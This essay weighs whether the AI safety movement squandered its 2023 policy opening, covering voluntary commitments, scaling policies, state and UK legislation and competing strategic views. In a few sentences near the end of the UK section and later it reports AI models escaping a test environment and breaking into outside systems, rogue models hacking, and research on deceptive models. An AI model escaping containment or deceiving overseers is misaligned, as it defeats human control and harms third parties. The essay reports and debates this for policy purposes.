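# Did the AI safety movement squander its 2023 opening?

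## The 2023 surge of attention and the policies that followed

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some of the work concerns existing failures, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice. Much of it concerns possible catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or AI systems escaping human control. The AI safety movement is the loose set of researchers, non-profits, funders and campaigners who put catastrophic risk first. Until 2023 few politicians had heard of it. Within about a year, its concerns reached the US Senate, the White House and a summit of governments in England. People inside and outside the movement have argued ever since over whether it made good use of the opening.

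### Who makes up the movement

Research organisations are the oldest part of the movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was founded in 2000. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is much younger and mixes research with politics. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risk from AI through research, field-building, and advocacy". Among the more specialised groups, METR tests models for dangerous abilities, and GovAI, a British research centre, studies how governments might regulate the companies that build them.

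Much of the movement's money has come from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), a grant-maker that mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campaign groups came later. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023; its volunteers hold street protests and want companies to stop training more capable models. ControlAI, a London non-profit, mainly tries to persuade legislators.

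Some people who worry about catastrophe work for the AI companies anyway. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Some of these employees think careful people should be present when the technology is developed, but some campaigners think this leads careful people to build it themselves.

Treating the movement as one actor is a simplification. It has no membership list, common leadership or agreed programme, and its parts sometimes work against each other. PauseAI's supporters have demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, where some employees share their fears. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head at the time joined OpenAI's board. "The movement accepted voluntary commitments" is therefore shorthand. Typically a few organisations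 accepted them, a few objected, and the rest had no say. Anyone who claims that the movement should have acted differently needs to identify which organisation had the choice.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, letting people who had never thought about AI try it themselves. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025). GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023.

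Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute lists 31,810 signatures. In this debate, a pause means a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met.

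A pause of this kind applies only to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. Lawmakers need a threshold that stays fixed for a while, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 statute sets it at 10^26 operations. A company that trains frontier models is called a frontier developer. Training costs so much that there are few of these companies, which makes them easier to regulate, in principle, than an industry of thousands of small firms.

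On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee to regulate his own industry. His proposals included a combination of licensing and testing requirements before a model's release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. Senators of both parties at the hearing, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a federal agency to monitor and license AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

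Much of the hearing was about evaluations, which test what a model can do (such as break into a protected network) or tends to do (such as deceive its users) to judge its risk. Speakers had different kinds of testing in mind. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the session, Senator Richard Blumenthal asks about independent laboratories that would issue scorecards, like nutrition labels for AI. Altman likes the idea; he thinks companies should publish their own test results before release, and that independent audits matter too. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wants outside scientists to get access to models before wide release, in a process like a clinical trial.

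All of these are evaluations, which can't stop a dangerous model by themselves. Their effect depends on who has to act on a bad result. A licensing agency could refuse the permit, while a company that tests its own model decides what happens next unless a law requires otherwise. This difference recurs in the dispute over 2023 because almost everyone favoured testing, and people could support it without taking a position on who should have the power to block a model.

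On 30 May, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

The White House's first response was to announce, in July 2023, voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed, among other things, to internal and external security testing before public release and to investment in cybersecurity. No authority can enforce such commitments or fine a company for breaking them, though a regulator may still go after a company that deceives its customers about what it does. The World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* otherwise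 welcomes the announcement but concedes that there is very little anyone can do about a signatory that ignores the safeguards or applies them reluctantly.

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first scaling policy, which it called its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A scaling policy is a company's own set of rules requiring certain safeguards before it continues training or releasing models, once tests show specified dangerous capabilities. For example, if an evaluation finds that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security and its controls on misuse before it continues. OpenAI published a policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Such a policy is more specific than a general pledge to be careful, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. But it is voluntary, and the company writes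 the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and can rewrite the document.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it directed the government to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. An executive order can have legal force because it draws on powers granted by Congress, but a sitting president can revoke it. On 1 November the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a non-binding declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

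### The policy window

A policy window is a period when attention to a problem makes policy easier to change than usual. The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard version of the idea in 1984. He argued that recognition of a problem, work on possible solutions and the political mood develop largely independently, and that a window opens, usually briefly, when all three come together.

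ChatGPT and the letters of 2023 clearly led people to recognize a problem. It's less clear that a worked-out solution was ready, or that the politics of Congress would have let one pass, and much of the disagreement about 2023 is about these two conditions. If either was missing, the year brought great publicity but only a modest opportunity. The movement's choices matter much more if both were present or within reach.

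The mood then changed. On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Later that year, Leicht (2024) looked back on the period since ChatGPT's release in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* and concluded that the window had probably been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

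### US federal law in December 2026

Some jurisdictions now have binding laws on frontier AI, meaning statutes, regulations or treaties that create duties and penalties for breaking them. Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year to the day after his veto. House (2025), in *AI Legal Watch*, describes it as the first state statute that specifically addresses frontier AI development, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey from the autumn of 2026, adds New York, whose law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois, where yearly independent audits begin in 2028. The survey also lists a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models too. The contrast that troubles the movement's critics therefore concerns the US federal government specifically,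 which has authority over most of the leading developers at once.

In the first week of December 2026, Congress has several bipartisan proposals before it that would make safety measures mandatory, but Tam notes that none has become law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports and independent audits, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A Democratic co-author was still reworking the text on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Earlier in the autumn, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September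 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, so a federal law may still pass. But there is no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final bill, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from the first week of December carried by WPXI.

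Washington instead has another round of voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December the White House announced target dates for carrying it out. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

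A few federal measures do affect AI. On 3 December, Trump also signed a permitting law that requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Tighter curbs on the sale of AI chips to China were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The ordinary law on fraud and negligence also applies to AI companies, as it does to anyone else. None of this sets rules for how a developer tests, secures or releases a frontier model. The reporting duty under Biden's order came closest to doing so, but it ended with the order.

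In May 2023, senators from both parties voiced support for an agency that would license AI. Three and a half years later, no federal statute requires developers even to test a frontier model before releasing it.

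## The charge that safety advocates asked for too little

The charge is that the AI safety movement could have won much more from the attention of 2023, but failed to because of its own choices. Those who make it would argue roughly as follows. In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, and senators of both parties talked about a licensing agency. No government lets the owner of a nuclear plant decide alone whether the plant is safe, and legislators could see without technical training that the same should go for AI. A movement that believed its own warnings would have taken a bill to Congress and fought for it. Instead, many of its best-connected people helped the companies write rules for themselves and helped governments set up tests that nobody had to act on, assuming that law would follow. The companies kept racing, public attention faded, and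 by the time anyone tried to pass a serious bill, the industry was prepared to oppose it.

This charge is a claim about what would have happened if safety advocates had asked for more, so no single vote or document can settle it. But it has parts that can be tested against evidence.

### Five premises

The charge needs all five of these premises.

| Premise | How it could be false | Sections that test it |
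|---|---|---|
| 1. 2023 was a real opening for policy. | Politicians were curious about AI but had no intention of legislating. | Whether Congress could have passed a binding law in 2023 |
| 2. More than voluntary measures was attainable. | Opponents would have stopped any binding law, however well advocates campaigned. | Whether Congress could have passed a binding law in 2023; Lobbying and election spending; Labour unions, artists and civil-rights groups as possible allies; International summits and binding agreements |
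| 3. The movement chose or accepted less. | Advocates asked for binding law and lost. | What safety advocates asked for in 2023; Whether backing company scaling policies held back regulation |
| 4. The choice was avoidable on what people knew then. | The better strategy is visible only in hindsight. | Whether a bill was ready when attention peaked; Lobbying and election spending |
| 5. The loss mattered. | Later laws made up for it, or the missing law would have done little. | California's SB 1047 and the state laws after its veto; Congress in 2025 and 2026 |

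The charge fails if any of its premises is false. Without an opening, or without anything better to win, the movement had nothing to squander. If advocates fought for binding law and lost, they didn't settle for less. If nobody could have known better at the time, the movement was unlucky. And if missing the opportunity made no difference, the mistake was harmless.

The charge can be doubtful even if each of its five premises is plausible. Someone who finds each premise 80% likely, and treats the five as independent, should give the whole charge only about a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). That is probably too low, because the premises aren't independent. A bigger opening would also have made a law easier to get.

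The second premise is also a matter of degree. Perhaps advocates could not have won a licensing agency but could have won a short statute requiring companies to report their test results. A more limited version of the charge would then still hold.

### Four different complaints

People who make this charge blame different mistakes. Some think the movement was too soft because it accepted self-regulation. Others think it hid the risk of extinction from lawmakers. Still others say it was unprepared, with no legislative text and hardly any lobbyists, or that it had too few allies outside its own circle.

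Staying quiet about extinction and asking for too little are separate faults, and a group can have one without the other. It could lobby hard for licensing while talking only about cyberattacks, or warn every senator about extinction but have no bill to propose. The remedies can also conflict, because bolder demands may drive away potential allies. A demand to ban the most advanced AI, for example, might put off a trade union that wants protection for jobs and has no view on extinction.

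### The complaint about softness in 2023

The charge was already being made in autumn 2023. Soon after Anthropic published its scaling policy, *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, by the AI governance researcher Akash Wasil (2023), set out three objections to relying on such policies.

His first objection was that governments should manage catastrophic risks, and that a company's promises shouldn't become a reason to keep governments out. His second was that the policies depended on tests that didn't exist. Aviation and nuclear power have long, detailed safety protocols, while AI researchers had neither a full list of dangerous capabilities nor reliable ways to measure the ones they knew about.

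The third objection was about competition. A company that finds a dangerous capability and needs two years to learn how to control it will feel pressure to carry on anyway if it believes a competitor is two months behind. Wasil pointed out that Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that helped develop Anthropic's policy, had both written that a company could break its commitments if it feared that an irresponsible competitor would get there first.

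He wanted binding rules and listed three options. The strongest was a global cap on the computing power anyone could use to develop AI. A US licensing agency was weaker, though it could have had emergency powers to impose a national cap. The third was an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because Wasil identified the weakness of voluntary policies before anyone could see their results and while Congress was still interested. It's much weaker evidence for the second, because he named no bill or sponsor and didn't argue that Congress had the votes to pass one. He was also milder than many later critics. He praised both organisations for seeking ways to handle the danger and thought voluntary commitments could help, but he complained that the organisations hadn't done enough to make the limits of such commitments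 clear to policymakers.

Some critics still make this complaint, and they now demand more. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, replied that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that governments must prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). By that standard, even the licensing agency that senators discussed in 2023 might have been too little, since it could have licensed superintelligence. How timid the movement's requests look depends partly on what the critic thinks would have been enough.

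### Why the movement was unprepared

By the summer of 2023, people inside the movement were already asking what had gone wrong. In one online discussion, a long-time reader of its work asked why, after some twenty years of worry about AI, nobody had prepared for the public to start listening. The reader said the movement had no press materials for a general audience, no stock answers to predictable objections and no advocates with contacts in Washington, but admitted that these gaps were easier to see in retrospect.

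One participant rejected the premise and argued that the movement had done well. Major newspapers covered the risk sympathetically, the public was receptive, well-known scientists had signed the extinction statement, and the British government was paying for safety research. This came only months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's donors. The participant argued that only someone who thought survival required strict international treaties could call the result an utter failure.

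That is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody was listening. It only weakly rebuts the charge that safety advocates asked for too little, because the critics think the movement settled for publicity and research money.

Several other participants recalled that many researchers had expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly, perhaps from a small team working in secret. Anyone who believed that had little reason to train lobbyists, because there would be no long public phase in which to use them. The belief turned out to be wrong, but decisions based on it weren't careless. It's a weaker excuse for the period after 2020, when a number of these people became convinced by OpenAI's GPT-3 that large language models mattered. They then had more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

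Some people saw the change coming. A researcher at the Center for AI Safety had expected a flood of interest as early as 2022 and had moved much of their time from technical work to outreach. This is probably the best evidence in the discussion that preparation was possible. A researcher at one of the companies had foreseen that AI risk would become mainstream, but not how abruptly. They had assumed that the movement's requests would grow gradually as more people were persuaded, and later wished that it had prepared large requests in advance.

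Some people in the movement also resisted politics itself. In 2022 organisers ran a contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk, and many on the same forum disliked it because they thought it was too close to campaigning. One organiser thought such attitudes had discouraged people who wanted to do advocacy.

The picture of an empty Washington was exaggerated, though. A participant who had been there for about eighteen months knew 10 to 20 people working on AI policy fairly well and had met perhaps 100 more, most of whom had started before 2022. They had worked on restricting China's access to advanced chips, and they tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, against the 30% or more that was common on the forum. This matters for the third premise, because some of those who asked for modest measures thought the danger was smaller and gave more weight to what a policy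 would do if no catastrophe came, though others may have lacked courage.

The fullest version of the complaint came in 2025 from Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, he argues that good policy ideas don't spread by themselves and that the movement paid for far too much research and far too little advocacy. He counts at least three governance researchers for every advocate and describes a backlog of proposals that nobody had turned into usable drafts. He mostly blames the main funders, who he says employ academic researchers who undervalue political work and judge grant applications too informally.

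His own organisation illustrates the problem. It started in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate hearing, with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe has a stake in the argument, because the first post was partly an appeal for money to keep the group open after the usual donors had turned it down. That's a reason to check his numbers, but the chronology is still awkward for the movement.

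### Too few allies

The complaint about narrowness has some support from insiders too. Around 2019, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then one of the main centres for research on extinction risks, discussed a growing split between researchers in "AI ethics", who mostly studied existing harms, and those in "AI safety". One of them thought the split could get much worse once AI risk became mainstream news, and proposed joint conference visits and papers explaining each camp's concerns in the other's language, but nobody had time to do it. In 2023, the same person still thought the institute's staff had spent their time on better things, such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which had reached people at the United Nations.

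Some advocates also think the movement worked too closely with the Biden administration and so gave Republicans a reason to oppose policies that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agrees that it was careless to push for an executive order with only one party behind it. But he doubts the damage was lasting, because the Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks.

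### Alfour's case against discretion

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, is the main proponent of the view that the movement was too quiet. He argued in February 2026 that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the risk that it could cause human extinction, and that the obvious remedy was to tell them. In his view, most AI policy organisations worried instead about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming extreme. Experts had warned ControlAI that lawmakers wouldn't tolerate talk of extinction, and some had recommended sticking to current issues.

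Alfour divides political work into four steps: getting attention, giving information, persuading people and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest, because people who understand that they might die already care. The hard parts are getting a meeting and finding something useful for each lawmaker to do.

Alfour calls the force that kept the movement from this work "the Spectre". He means a pattern, not a conspiracy, in which anyone worried about extinction can always find a more comfortable project than talking about it. An investor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or test its models, and a policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to policymakers. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour thinks that together they left the public and its leaders to hear about the danger ten years too late.

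The theory is hard to test because almost any work other than ControlAI's can count as a symptom, and Alfour invites readers who want to object to ask themselves why. It also treats different kinds of work as competing when they may help each other. A critic looking for evidence of ControlAI's influence found a speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, a Welsh member of parliament. Much of the speech was about experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

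Even ControlAI was not yet systematically briefing lawmakers about extinction risk in 2023. It began with shorter campaigns on the Bletchley summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly because those were the campaigns it could get money for.

Green-Lowe's experience in Washington was different. When his staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional staffers tended to stare blankly and end the meeting quickly, but they invited his staff back after hearing about mandatory security audits. He and Alfour agree that the movement neglected lawmakers, but they disagree about what it should have told them.

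### What ControlAI achieved in Britain

Alfour's main evidence is ControlAI's record with British politicians. ControlAI puts the number it has briefed since November 2024 at over 150, along with the prime minister's office. The early results surprised people in the movement. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post from April 2025 on LessWrong, the forum where many of them talk, gives a "33% conversion rate" for lawmakers, achieved without any existing political network. Public supporters of the campaign passed 100 by December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). Alfour claimed 112 in February 2026, and ControlAI reported 125 by 5 May, a figure that appears in an outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

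A critic went through the list of 112 and counted 35 members of the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 seats. The rest sat in the House of Lords, which has much less power, or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic noted that 33 MPs had signed another motion early that February, and suspected that about as many would sign most things critical of AI. They searched for five of the 35, chosen at random, and found that only Lake had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. The critic doubted that any MP counted an AI takeover among their top five issues.

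Alfour replied that he was arguing that experts had been wrong to call these subjects unmentionable, not writing an impact report. He added that the critic had overlooked the 150 briefings and two House of Lords debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible international moratorium. The critic conceded having missed the debates but wasn't much impressed, since the Lords discuss several subjects every working day. In any case, the critic said, Alfour had accused everyone who took another route of something close to moral failure, which required proof that his own route worked better.

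Another reader's objection may be more important. Signing a statement is easy, the reader argued, but passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires legislators who have really changed their minds. Alfour answered that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder than the last, and that a signature was an early one.

Alfour is right on the narrow point that superintelligence wasn't too extreme a subject to raise in Britain in 2025, since dozens of elected politicians signed a warning about it. But signing was fairly easy. The text that lawmakers endorsed, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, asks the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign that without departing from party policy. The lawmakers who agreed to a briefing were also probably more interested than those who ignored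 the email, so the conversion rate would likely fall if ControlAI tried to reach everyone.

Events since February partly address the critic's doubt. That month, the Labour peer Lord Hunt publicly argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. By July the former Labour MP Luciana Berger, now in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's push to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government halt a runaway AI system as a last resort (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

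On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around the human authorities in charge. It would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building one (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban.

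Sobel and Clement-Jones have done more than sign a statement, but neither has changed the law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government also rejected the kill switch. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave Sobel's bill little chance of getting past its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

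It's also hard to say how much of the shift in Parliament ControlAI caused. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents soon afterwards. News like that would have made lawmakers more receptive to anyone with a bill. ControlAI had one ready, which Green-Lowe thinks the movement lacked in 2023.

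The British campaign makes the fourth premise more plausible, since a small group with no political network got a hearing by sending emails and speaking plainly, and others could have tried the same earlier. But ControlAI began its briefings a year after the Bletchley summit and still found politicians willing to listen. This suggests that the British window hadn't closed and that staying quiet in 2023 only caused a delay. For Alfour, who thinks the companies are already racing towards superintelligence, even a short delay could be disastrous. Someone who expects superintelligence to take decades has much less reason to accept the fifth premise.

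## Three replies to the charge

People who reject the charge give three different replies. Some think the voluntary commitments of 2023 were a first step towards law. Others think no strong law was on offer, so there was nothing to squander. A third group thinks the movement's real mistake was to push for binding law too early. These replies partly contradict each other, so a defender of the movement can't simply combine them.

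### Voluntary steps can lead to law

The forecaster and policy writer Peter Wildeford makes the best case for starting with promises in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which he wrote at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In his account, a company first adopts an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its RSP. Governments and groups of companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies work out how to meet those goals, and the methods that prove workable become industry practice. If too few companies follow that practice, or it proves inadequate, legislators can make it binding and add duties that no company volunteered for.

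Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where early airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations. He says these later formed the foundation for federal rules. This order lets lawmakers see whether a rule works before they impose it on everyone. To warn against skipping that stage, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires environmental reviews of large projects. Full reviews can take more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment.

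A common practice can also matter in court before any legislature acts. When someone harmed by a company sues it for negligence, the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care, and courts often look at what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, a developer that skips the tests will have a harder time defending itself. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, so it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe.

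This reply is mainly an objection to the third premise, that the movement accepted less than it could have had. If Wildeford is right, advocates who backed voluntary commitments were taking the first step towards binding law. The reply also weakens the fifth premise, because a delay does little harm if good statutes arrive in time.

Wildeford himself isn't confident that they will. Companies can withdraw their promises. Google said in 2018 that it wouldn't develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped the commitment in early 2025. Competition makes this more likely, as Wasil worried in 2023. Legislators also tend to learn from accidents, which they couldn't do after one that killed everyone. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911, which killed 78 people, led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. AI may also not have the decades that aviation had to develop its standards. Wildeford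 concludes that governments may have to step in earlier than usual and risk making some bad rules.

He therefore agrees with the critics that binding law is needed, but disagrees with them about whether voluntary commitments bring it closer. One of Wildeford's readers suggested that such commitments might even do harm by giving people a false sense of safety.

The aviation example also helps him less than it seems to, because it is at least as good an example of early binding law. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, when passenger airlines were still tiny. The act, which industry leaders had asked for, introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft.

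In Europe the law came first. AI companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice and follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. A company that abandons the code still has its duties under the act, whereas an American company that abandoned its scaling policy in 2024 faced no comparable federal law. The best American candidate for Wildeford's full sequence is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

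### No strong law was on offer

A politician can support "regulation" without risk until someone proposes a particular rule. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* describes how company heads pleaded with senators to regulate them in 2023, and how this agreement quickly broke down once people had to discuss how regulation would work. On this view, the talk of a licensing agency that May was never an offer. The view contradicts the second premise, that more than voluntary measures was attainable, and in its strongest form it holds that there was no opening at all.

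Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models under either Biden or Trump, which gives this reply some support. If timid requests in 2023 were the main obstacle, the bolder campaigns that followed should have done better. But those campaigns faced opponents who had had time to organise, so a bill that failed in 2025 might have done better two years earlier.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, also thought the movement's campaigning mattered less than its members supposed, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published in late 2023, he predicted that substantial regulation would come by default.

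Barnett was criticising what he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the premise in many stories about AI catastrophe that society would ignore the danger or do little about it. This made sense to people who expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly from a small, secretive team. Barnett thought it far more likely that AI would improve visibly over years, and that governments would tighten the rules as it did. He pointed to Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the hearings in Congress, which had all come while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He thought the new language models had done more to prompt them than any special push by the movement.

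Barnett therefore wanted advocates to worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be any good. His cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. Some people think it discouraged research on cryptography and left computers less secure. He preferred careful messages and expert-guided policymaking to broad public campaigns. He also gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

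If Barnett's argument is right, the fifth premise, that the loss mattered, is false, because advocates lose little by failing to win a law that will come anyway. The argument fits poorly with the claim that Congress was unwilling to act. Someone could believe that Congress was unwilling in 2023 but would act later, though the length of the delay would then matter.

Barnett's forecast clearly recommended restraint in public campaigning. But it was published after the executive order of 30 October, when seven companies had already made their White House commitments and Anthropic had already released its RSP. It can't explain those choices, though it may have affected plans for 2024. One reader admitted that much of the community had misjudged how much regulation would come and how soon, but thought Barnett was "counting our chickens before they hatch" and was overconfident in dismissing advocacy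 (*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*). This shows that people in the movement found the forecast plausible, but I know of no organisation that cancelled a campaign because of it. The fight over SB 1047 the next year also suggests that many advocates weren't waiting for regulation to arrive by itself.

Three years later, Barnett's broad forecast looks too optimistic about timing. Trump revoked the executive order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In 2026 Just Security wrote that federal bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in committee and that only California and New York had imposed enforceable duties on frontier developers. Other states have acted since. The forecast about deception covers about eight more years.

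He was more accurate about what would move governments. The Trump administration had openly committed to leaving AI alone, but it intervened dramatically after Anthropic's Mythos model showed alarming skill at cyberattacks, as the host of ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* recalls. By September 2026 lawmakers had also proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to hacks by rogue models, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). Barnett's worry about hasty rules seems justified too. ChinaTalk's guest, the policy researcher Anton Leicht, thinks the government's response to Mythos focuses far too much on cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair vulnerable software, but it would do little against a model that could design new pathogens. If governments tend to legislate in a hurry after a scare, it helps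 to have a good draft law ready, which some critics say the movement lacked in 2023.

### The movement pushed for binding law too early

Leicht agrees with the critics that the movement used its opportunity badly, but he thinks it tried to regulate too soon. This contradicts the third premise, because a movement that overreached didn't settle for less. He also doubts the second, because he thinks the opportunity was too small for an ambitious law.

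His December 2024 essay starts with the politics of regulating capabilities that don't exist yet. Such a law imposes paperwork and reporting duties on companies immediately but brings no noticeable benefit until dangerous systems arrive, so it is easy to attack and few voters are grateful for it.

Advocates also need frightening arguments to justify such a law. Leicht says that policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but that the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came away thinking AI-assisted pathogens were a more urgent problem than the evidence warranted. When later evidence suggested that current models posed only limited biological risks, the advocates who had stressed this danger lost credibility. He fears that officials will be slower to believe the next warning, even if it's better founded.

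The third downside was an organised opposition. Smaller companies and academics who favour open-source software criticised SB 1047, and most kept opposing it after its supporters made substantial concessions. Leicht expects these opponents to be more effective next time, because they now know each other and have practised their arguments.

Leicht's July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* adds a technical reason for waiting. The EU first wrote its AI Act for finished AI systems, then had to add rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computation used in training. Developers soon found they could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same trouble. This is a real problem, but it hasn't made legislation impossible. California's 2025 statute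 still uses a training threshold, and lawmakers can let an agency update such a threshold.

Leicht would have used the window to build institutions like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up to study and test advanced models. The institutes attracted expertise and met much less resistance than regulation, and he expected their advice to carry weight once the dangers became more concrete. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently later. The Mythos episode gives this view some support. Leicht blames the government's overreaction partly on its lack of expertise, which left it without a more modest way to respond.

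Institutions weren't a safe choice either. Leicht himself warned in 2024 that the American institute was in danger because of its link to Biden's order, and in June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name. An institute that can test a model but can't stop its release also doesn't address the critics' main complaint.

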